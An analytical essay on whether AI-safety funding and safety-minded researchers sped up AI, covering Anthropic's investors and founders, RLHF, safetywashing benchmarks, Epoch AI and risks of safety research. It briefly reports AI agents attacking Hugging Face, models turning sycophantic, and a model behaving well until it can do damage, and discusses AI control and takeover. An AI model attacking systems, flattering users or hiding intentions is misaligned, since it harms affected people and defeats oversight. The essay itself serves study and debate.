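| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic |
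| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith moves from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of his work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs before it builds or releases more capable models. Carlsmith, who had worked full time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until about 2024. Paul Christiano, once a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, was for a time a trustee of the body Anthropic set up to choose directors.

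Karnofsky also has a very large financial interest in the company through his wife. In a July 2025 interview with him for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, made the company's finances public. It lists about 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each co-founder's shares at $14 billion.

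*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published the day after trading began, put each founder's holding at about $20 billion, or 1.8% of a company worth around $1.1 trillion. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Wiblin's figure was probably too low even in 2025, because investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and 1.8% of that is $1.1 billion.

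All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a promise worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the pledges are not legally binding. According to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026), Amodei will also keep the right to vote shares that he gives to two charity funds.

Karnofsky called the worry about his finances "a totally legitimate concern" and told listeners not to take people at AI companies at their word, himself included. He also said he had never cared much about money. His stake is a reason to give little weight to any claim of his that only an insider could check, but it does not make his arguments wrong.

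### Was the Anthropic money philanthropy?

Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. Fortune reported in 2025 that the couple had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns, so at least part of the profit is now meant for charity. But the original money was an investment, not a grant, and by the time of the share offering the Times expected it to be worth billions.

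Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This resembles philanthropy with a long delay, and it depends on the investor keeping his word. The donations can also easily fall through, as the FTX stake shows. It sold for 77% more than FTX had paid, but all the proceeds went to repay customers who lost money when the exchange collapsed.

Anthropic could buy chips with invested money as easily as with donated money, so investments should count when assessing whether people worried about AI sped it up. They are mostly irrelevant to how much a foundation should grant to AI safety. A cap on AI safety's share of Tallinn's or Moskovitz's giving would not have limited their investments in Anthropic, and might even have left them with more money to invest in it.

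Unlike a grant, an investment also gives a funder a financial reason to want the lab to succeed, and it ties the funder's later giving to AI share prices. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic because he thought it might bias him in the company's favour. He also did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he believed increased the danger. One newcomer to the field has reported hearing complaints that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This is hearsay, but the shareholdings and the marriage make it hard for Open Philanthropy to disprove.

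### Would Anthropic have started without them?

Tallinn argues that prominent AI researchers have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He says the founders took money from people like him because they did not want investors' demand for profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that having such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit. He also says that a world in which he had declined to invest does not look obviously better to him.

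Tallinn has an interest in this conclusion, but what happened later supports it. Amazon and Google now hold Anthropic shares worth about $316 billion, more than twice the combined holdings of its seven founders, and more than 400 venture investors have bought in. The share offering raised about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares taken up by the underwriters, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. FTX's $500 million is about half a percent of that. Investors were less eager to fund AI in 2021 than in 2026, so the comparison overstates how easily the first round could have come from other investors.

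If the early backers changed anything, they probably changed how Anthropic behaved in its first two years. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Venture capitalists might have pushed for a launch. If so, the safety-minded money slowed the race a little at first, though it also helped establish a company that later competed hard in it.

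Anthropic's founders are harder to replace than its investors. If they had not feared AI, they would have had less reason to leave OpenAI, and some might never have worked there. Because they moved from one lab to another, the number of people working on capabilities did not change. Any acceleration from Anthropic's founding must have come from the extra investment it attracted or the pressure it put on its rivals.

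### Did the founders intensify the race?

The more serious charge concerns what the founders did at OpenAI. In January 2020 four of the seven, Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by someone who has been an effective altruist since about 2013, argues that the laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model. The author thinks nobody would have been willing to spend that much without them.

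The essay also quotes Hao's account of how Amodei pressed for GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the most powerful training chips then available. Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model, when researchers considered a few dozen chips large scale. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for scaling up gradually. The finished model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

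Hao writes that Amodei wanted OpenAI to build the model as fast as it could and then hold it back, to allow time to make it safe before anyone else caught up. OpenAI instead began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. DeepMind responded by moving more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for the same, but their managers mostly refused until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

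Google's refusal to pool its computing power for one giant model, even after seeing GPT-3, is the best evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development. It means that another lab was probably not about to build something like GPT-3. One critic of Anthropic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

It is less clear how much of this was due to Anthropic's future founders. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever all wanted to scale up for their own reasons. Alec Radford, who was not in the safety group, built the first GPT model using a design that Google had invented. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have trained something like GPT-3, but later and perhaps on a smaller scale.

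Some defenders accept that the founders sped up AI but deny that this did harm. Christiano argued that if labs had moved more slowly, computing power would have kept getting cheaper while they left it unused. Someone would eventually have used it all at once, causing a dangerously sudden improvement in AI. He guessed that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that labs' demand for chips leads manufacturers to build more, as Nvidia did after ChatGPT, so slower labs would have left fewer unused chips than Christiano supposes. Nobody seems to have estimated how many fewer, and Christiano's conclusion depends on that number.

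### Karnofsky's case for staying in the race

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky responded to the general charge against safety-minded labs by disputing the idea that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Many people, he said, believe that every lab would like to go slowly but speeds up for fear of the others. If that were right, joining the race would be wrong in the way littering is, since everyone would gain if people who think alike all held back. He thinks this view is badly mistaken because too many of the people building AI do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, and will not slow down just because a more worried competitor does. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring.

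Karnofsky imagined that everyone in the world who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He predicted "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He expected other companies to take the investment and much of the talent, so most of the delay would come from the people who left the field altogether. He would welcome the delay by itself, but he still thought the outcome would be worse overall.

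His reason is that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do things that outsiders cannot. It can develop safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, and it can win recruits by behaving responsibly, which pushes rivals to do the same. It can also observe how powerful models behave in use and report this publicly. His examples included Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Others who defend the labs add that if worried people refuse to work on AI, the first effect is to leave the work to people who care less about the danger.

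All this concerns 2025, but the donors and founders made their decisions earlier. Wiblin pointed out that the field had two leading labs in 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that Anthropic joined them in 2021. The leaders of all three, he said, were quite anxious about AGI at the time. Karnofsky agreed that if the worried people had left ten years earlier, the slowdown would have been much larger, though still moderate, because others were close to noticing the same possibilities. He thought a delay was worth less then because people were doing little with the time.

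That concession matters more than his claim about 2025 for judging the founding of the labs. His point about wasted time is also open to dispute, because if AI had reached every stage a year later, the dangerous stages would have come a year later too. The value of that extra year depends on why the safety field grows. An early delay is worth about as much as a late one if the field grows steadily with time, but much less if it grows because better models give researchers something to study, which is close to Karnofsky's view.

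Karnofsky said he would have "egg on my face" if the heads of rival companies turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* reports that the leaders of nearly every frontier lab now call for an international agreement to slow or pause the most advanced work, with Hassabis the latest to do so. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky, but public calls commit them to little. Hassabis's actual proposal is for an American regulator that would vet whichever models the labs chose to submit, which the essay describes as weak.

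### Anthropic in 2026

Some early supporters expected Anthropic to stay slightly behind its rivals. Moskovitz reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Employees have since said this was at most a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. A month later, a leaked pitch to investors showed that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion.

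By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading AI labs. When a Chinese lab released a powerful open model (one that anyone can download and run), *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* said the model was by all accounts nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for a fraction of the price. Karnofsky's defenders can say this shows how many others would race whatever Anthropic did. But the essay says that American labs scaled up to stay ahead of China, and that they may have provoked China into racing.

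Anthropic's success also makes part of Karnofsky's argument harder to defend. It was easy to believe that the absence of a small lab would make little difference to the world. But Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion and has some of the best models available, so believing this now requires assuming that nearly all its researchers and investors would have been equally effective elsewhere. Much of the money might have been as useful elsewhere, but the founders' particular skills are less likely to have been as productive at a company they distrusted.

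The close Chinese competitor also weakens the case for safeguards at the frontier, because a lab's restraint protects the public less when a nearly equal model is available without it. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff turned to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run themselves. The incident is not evidence against Anthropic in particular, and a filter that sometimes obstructs defenders may still stop many attackers.

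Anthropic's conduct on its own promises is the main point in dispute. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to withhold models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. It issued a third version in 2026, and critics think the changes broke the spirit of the original, since a policy offers little protection if the company rewrites it when it becomes too burdensome. Karnofsky had warned in 2025 that anyone who took such a policy for an ironclad commitment would be disappointed. He wanted people to judge the company by its whole record compared with its competitors'. One employee, who joined in 2021 and had listed a severe or wilful breach of the policy among their possible reasons for resigning, has stayed. The employee still thinks Anthropic is an extraordinarily good way to help, and says this view rests partly on information that is not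 public.

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so they can overrule investors who want to cut spending on safety as well as those who want more caution. Pollard reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. These arrangements did not reassure Moskovitz. As the offering gave Anthropic more than $80 billion to spend, he was worrying publicly that the company, and AI as a whole, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

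## How can safety research itself do harm?

A donor who has never backed a lab can still pay for research that labs use. That research may directly raise the capabilities of AI systems, an effect called capability spillover. It may also do harm without raising capabilities, for instance by leading a company to believe that a dangerous system is ready for release.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

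Critics usually give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and by 2023 it was a key part of how the leading labs trained their models.

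Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and because a model might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human ratings were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these problems. He built the basic version partly to get people working on fixes.

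The method moved into products quickly. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, led a team that applied it to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some team members then began putting it into products. Much of this happened during Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI.

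RLHF speeds up AI development mainly by making models more useful. A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, so users have to word their prompts carefully to get an answer to a question. RLHF trains the model to follow their instructions, which makes it much easier to sell.

The size of this effect is disputed. In a footnote he added later, Christiano offered what he called wild guesses: that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

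One critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models already were. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI.

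RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect, and the evidence on how large a part is thin. OpenAI had released one version of its earlier model with RLHF and one with simpler training on highly rated answers, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies to users. This argument depends mostly on one observer's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. If the guess is right, RLHF may have made the difference between a product people would pay for and one they wouldn't.

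These estimates range from days to perhaps a couple of months. Ryan Greenblatt guessed at least six months, but his guess covered everything that altruistically motivated staff did at OpenAI.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF could not have been good. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work changed nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by raising capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that a capability gain has to be weighed against the safety gain. He is right that the commenter's argument fails, but the more inevitable RLHF was, the less credit he can claim for the alignment research it made possible.

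### Attempts to measure spillover

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace arguments of this kind with measurements. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score. They weighted the tests by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results along which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the same models on various safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

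| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −50% |
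| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average. A developer can therefore raise the first four scores just by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They most strongly criticized scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI that outperforms them. They thought many of its methods were general capability research under another name.

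The correlations don't measure spillover, though. They show that more capable models do better on a safety test, not that work on the test makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't show that a project is harmless either. Models became more sycophantic as they grew more capable, yet a lab that fixed the problem might well have a more attractive product to sell.

Later work makes the numbers look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Averaging accuracy on safe records with accuracy on unsafe records gave a score that had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.16 with the same test,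 down from 0.85 on the first nine models they tried.

Whether more capable models rate as safer or less safe depends on what a benchmark counts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

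*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) nevertheless proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities, measured as in *Safetywashing*, stayed below a set limit. This test would be hard to use. A new project has no results to correlate, and the R-Judge figures suggest that a project could pass or fail depending on which models the fund picked.

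### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data on how fast AI is advancing and what might slow it down. Governments, safety researchers, labs and investors all use its work. Its benchmarks can raise capabilities because developers can use a good test to see which of their experiments worked, and they can advertise a high score.

The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch withholds. Epoch can test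 any company's models on the problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. But Epoch's own account says the contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it didn't make OpenAI's name public.

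There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. It could still have used them to compare versions of its models, which its rivals could not do. That advantage is real but small compared with everything else that goes into a frontier model, and OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems without Epoch.

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded a start-up called Mechanize. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gave the company's purpose as "the full automation of the economy", as soon as possible. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks such as fixing software. It sells these simulations to the leading labs, which use the models' grades on the tasks as a training signal. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called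 Besiroglu "a traitor".

Open Philanthropy funded the previous employer of Mechanize's founders, and some critics have said that it in effect funded Mechanize. Nobody has shown that the founders built Mechanize's products while they worked there. The grants may still have helped Mechanize by paying the founders to study what limits AI progress and by giving them a reputation in the field. But the three founders had argued in public for some time that fears of AI were overblown, and people with those views and skills might well have started an AI company without the grants, perhaps sooner.

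The charge of betrayal also assumes that Epoch was a safety organization. Jaime Sevilla, its director, says he started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he has since grown more sceptical of the risks and now favours faster progress, though his staff disagree among themselves. Epoch as an organization takes no side. Epoch AI's *Funders* acknowledges that many of Epoch's projects may advance the state of the art, and says Epoch chooses them to improve public understanding. It also discloses that Epoch holds some AI and semiconductor stocks.

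The same page lists about $25 million in grants from Coefficient Giving before October 2026, including $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving has since increased its support. According to its letter *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, staff recommended a $68 million renewal over three years so that Epoch could roughly triple its capacity. The funder knew about both FrontierMath and Mechanize by then, so it must think better public information is worth the spillover, though the letter describes only the benefits. The net effect of public information about AI is unusually hard to judge because the same chart can alarm a regulator and encourage an investor.

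### Training programmes

Donors also pay to bring people into AI safety. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Some MATS graduates go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few may move into capabilities work, where their training in how models behave is useful. But even those who stay in safety can help a lab grow, by making its products more reliable or by making it look like a responsible place to work. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who responded to Schmied's list of downside risks, thought this boost to a lab's image was the most serious item on the list. In his view, companies such as Anthropic recruit idealistic young people for safety work that is little more than public relations.

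Whether a training programme for safety researchers does harm depends partly on who would have taken its graduates' jobs otherwise. If a lab had already decided to hire ten safety researchers, a graduate who takes one of those jobs mostly displaces another applicant. The lab may save a little on recruitment, which it can spend on capabilities, and may get someone who cares more about catastrophic risks than the other applicant did. If the graduate would have gone into AI anyway and the programme moved them from capabilities to safety, it slowed capabilities slightly. The programme added to capabilities only if it brought in someone from outside the field who ended up doing the work of a capabilities researcher. We therefore can't tell whether a programme did harm just by counting how many of its graduates work at labs.

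Coefficient Giving now also tries to move people out of frontier labs. Its Project Tailwind looks for people to found new safety organizations, and the funder thinks many of the best candidates work at those labs. That makes sense if outside organizations have become more useful than extra safety staff at a lab, but it doesn't show that the graduates who went to labs did harm there.

### False reassurance and misuse

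Safety work can mislead people even if it has no effect on capabilities. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that answered "unsafe" to every question on R-Judge would get a headline score of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models they scored got less than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company that picked its model by that score might choose one that can't tell them apart.

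Ren and colleagues give an example from Google DeepMind. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and, for comparison, includes questions that the accompanying text answers outright. The lab reported performance on these clear questions as a safety result, even though it mostly tracks capability, with a correlation of 77%.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, thinks alignment research as a whole gives this kind of cover. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, he said alignment research lets companies build whatever they want and call the problem solved once the system does what they intended. He expects most harm to come from careless or malicious people, and an obedient AI would serve them just as well. He would stop research on scalable oversight and on aligning superhuman systems,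 but not his own kind of work, which removes dangerous abilities from models.

Two papers raise some of the same concerns but reject his remedy. *Position* (2026) warns that methods for controlling a model's output are also useful to censors. It still opposes halting alignment research, because poorly aligned chatbots have already contributed to suicides and because the stakes rise as AI acts with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling AI may lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of catastrophic misuse. It recommends that researchers look for methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model's behaviour, and that they assess the potential for misuse in each paper.

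Casper and Shapira disagree mainly about where the danger lies. Casper puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–10% and thinks responsible developers can already make their systems fairly safe. Shapira puts it near 50%, largely because he expects developers to lose control whatever their intentions. Someone who agrees with Shapira has much more to gain from alignment research, if it works. Shapira doubts that today's research will work, but he objected to telling the public that it was harmful.

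### When research permits deployment

Casper's other argument is that safety research could make companies more willing to release AI systems. It draws on the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people ran them more. If safety research halves the risk of each AI deployment but leads companies to deploy three times as often, the total risk rises by about half.

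The same thing can happen with a single system. Suppose it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company deploys it, and safety research cuts this to 10%. If the company would have deployed it anyway, the research removes 20 percentage points of risk. If the company would have held it back at 30% but accepts 10%, the research adds 10 points, because without it there would have been no deployment. Let p be the chance that the company would have deployed regardless. The average change in risk, in percentage points, is

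−20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 30p

The research helps if this is negative, which happens only when p is greater than one third. At p = 50%, the research removes 5 points on average, and at p = 20% it adds 4.

More generally, the research helps only if p exceeds the remaining risk divided by the original risk. If it cuts the risk from 30% to 3%, the chance that the company would have deployed anyway has to be above 10%. If it cuts the risk only to 24%, that chance has to be above 80%. A modest improvement is therefore the most likely to backfire, if it is enough to change the company's mind. False reassurance raises the threshold further. If the company believes the risk has fallen from 30% to 10% when it is really 20%, p has to exceed two thirds rather than one third.

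The example leaves out the benefits of deployment and assumes that a company which holds a system back never releases it. The case for the research is stronger if the company would have released the system a year later with the risk still at 30%, or if a rival would have released an equally dangerous one, because either situation is much closer to one where deployment happens with or without the research.

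Recent failures suggest that companies don't always wait for safety research. Casper cites three from 2025 and early 2026: a dangerously flattering version of ChatGPT, xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler, and Grok producing fake nude images of real people. He says researchers understood how to prevent all three by the end of 2023. If companies release products without existing fixes, p is probably high for ordinary products. It could be lower for a system that might kill the people who release it. But they would bear only a tiny share of the total harm, so they may accept more risk than the public would.

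### Fewer warning signs

Donor-funded research can also lead companies to spend less of their own money on safety. Companies have their own reasons to prevent embarrassing or costly failures, and in a simple model they fund safety work until another dollar of it earns them no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for work that a company would have funded itself, the company can move that money to capabilities. The amounts are small because safety budgets are small, but if the donor's results are public, every lab can save money this way.

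A second version of the argument compares society to a thermostat. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who put more effort into safety. Failures then become less common, people relax, and the effort falls again. Research that prevents minor failures may therefore do little for safety in the long run, because it removes the alarm that would have prompted a bigger response. The main recent evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. AI companies have since had stronger commercial reasons to invest in security, and a grant that prevented the attack would also have prevented that reaction.

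Once an AI can take over, people may be unable to respond to the next failure. Those who accept the thermostat argument therefore want strong safeguards in place just before that point, and as many harmless warnings as possible until then. Some would even delay the use of AI control, measures such as close monitoring that limit the damage a misaligned system can do. They prefer grants for work that doesn't suppress warning signs, such as political advocacy, research on how to verify a treaty, or alignment methods meant only for much more powerful systems.

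This plan depends on knowing when AI is about to become able to take over, which nobody can predict with confidence. Safeguards also take time to install, and the response to a warning may come late or go too far. Christiano had already rejected a similar complaint about RLHF, that it hides problems people would otherwise fix properly. He thought that without RLHF, developers would have used cruder patches, and that the complaint was too optimistic that shallow problems would force people to find deep solutions. Casper's three examples support Christiano, since the companies got by with simple repairs. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack supports the thermostat view. Perhaps only large failures change much, in which case research that prevents minor ones removes few useful warnings.

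### Schmied's list and the replies

Schmied adds several channels that have little to do with either capabilities or deployment:

- **Policy:** bad regulation, political polarization or conflict between great powers. Concentrating control of AI makes tyranny easier, while spreading it widely makes misuse easier.
- **Human takeover:** work that keeps AI under human control may help a small group of people to seize power, which could be worse than an AI doing so.
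- **Relations with AI:** attempts to control AI systems could turn them against people. If the systems can suffer, controlling them could also be a serious wrong in itself.
- **Culture:** as the field grows and becomes more professional, its members may become less honest or think less clearly.

Schmied guesses a 60% chance that AI safety work has done net good so far, but is very unsure of that number. The list omits some familiar worries that Schmied finds unconvincing, such as that stories about dangerous AI teach models to behave dangerously, or that the field will lose credibility through false alarms.

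The replies mostly added to the list. One reader worried that effective altruists would pass on their own moral and intellectual mistakes to future AI systems, that fear of AI would drive someone to violence, and that AI would draw attention from other threats to humanity. Schmied found these interesting but probably minor. Another reader, Jamie Harris, raised the possibility that AI turns out to be safe and very useful, and safety work only delays the benefits. Schmied answered that a delay matters little to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, and that a permanent halt is unlikely because groups that want growth will eventually prevail. Harris agreed about the long-term future but said people with other values could still consider a long delay a serious harm.

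## Has AI safety funding done more harm than good so far?

Schmied's 60% is a verdict on the whole record, but no calculation stands behind it. A calculation needs a common unit for the benefits of safety work and the time lost to faster AI, and the obvious candidate is the probability of an AI catastrophe:

net change in risk = (months of acceleration × risk added per month) − risk removed

If the result is negative, the work did more good than harm. The two sides balance when

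months of acceleration = risk removed ÷ risk added per month

Suppose, for illustration, that funded work cut catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point, and that each month by which AI arrives sooner adds 0.1 points because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. The work would then break even if it also made AI arrive 10 months sooner (1 ÷ 0.1). If it cut risk by only half a point, it would break even at 5 months.

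Nobody has measured either of these inputs. Another possible unit is working time, which avoids guesses about probabilities. One forum participant used it to argue for slowing AI down. Someone with n months left before transformative AI can do n months of safety work, but if they delay AI by m months, a field of p people gains m × p months of work. By the same calculation, someone who speeds AI up by m months takes m × p months of work away from the field.

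Christiano guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In a field of 1,000 people, losing three days means losing 3,000 researcher-days, or about eight years of one person's time. His research may well have been worth more than that, but the loss is still significant. It also grows with the field, since the lost days are the ones just before advanced AI arrives.

### How much did safety-minded people speed AI up?

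The table applies the formula to the published guesses, using the illustrative 0.1 points a month and 1 point of risk removed. The guesses cover different things, so they cannot be added.

| What caused the acceleration | Estimate | Risk added (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | a few days | about 0.01 | −0.99 |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.09 | −0.98 to −0.91 |
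| Altruistically motivated staff at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years | 0.6 to 3.6 | −0.4 to +2.6 |

The last estimate, Ryan Greenblatt's, is a range that includes the 10-month break-even. But it covers the speed-up from people's actions rather than from funding, and Greenblatt called the speed-up from the 2017 grant's money "relatively tiny". Even if the total speed-up were three years, funders would have to be responsible for more than 28% of it (10 of 36 months) to exceed the break-even.

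Greenblatt also thought the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. A critic objected that the grant could do far more harm than good if it sped up the race by even 0.001%. Greenblatt expected a far larger speed-up, but said that 0.001% would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. The critic then guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh that benefit, but admitted that a decent counterargument might change their mind.

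If advanced AI takes 20 years to build, 0.001% of that time is under two hours and 0.1% is about a week. If each month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, a week adds 0.024. The two therefore disagreed about whether a slightly more careful OpenAI lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about one part in 4,000, and neither had data on that.

The estimates range from days to years mostly because some cover more than others. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the best argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF was a side issue.

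In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano gave a general reason to expect safety researchers to do little harm by speeding up AI. He said that even if he worked full time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the safety work that would suffer if AI went faster. Asked how his research might have been harmful, he put crowding out better alignment researchers near the top of his list and the possibility that "alignment" work would hasten dangerous AI at the bottom.

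One reply to him looks stronger now than when it was made. If the safety community was right about AI when most researchers were wrong, it might contribute as much to progress as a far larger group, because its members would know which ideas to pursue while everyone else was still working on other things.

Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks this is what happened. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) traces how alignment researchers at three labs first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. Geoffrey Irving took the approach from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the lab's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

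This history weakens the most common defence, that someone else would have done the same work soon afterwards. Ngo points out that the likeliest "someone else" was another safety-minded team using the same excuse. Suppose three such teams are about to release chatbots one month apart, and nobody else would release one for two years. If only the first team drops out, chatbots arrive a month later, but if all three do, they arrive two years later. Each team can correctly say that it made little difference, but a verdict on the whole community has to count the full two years.

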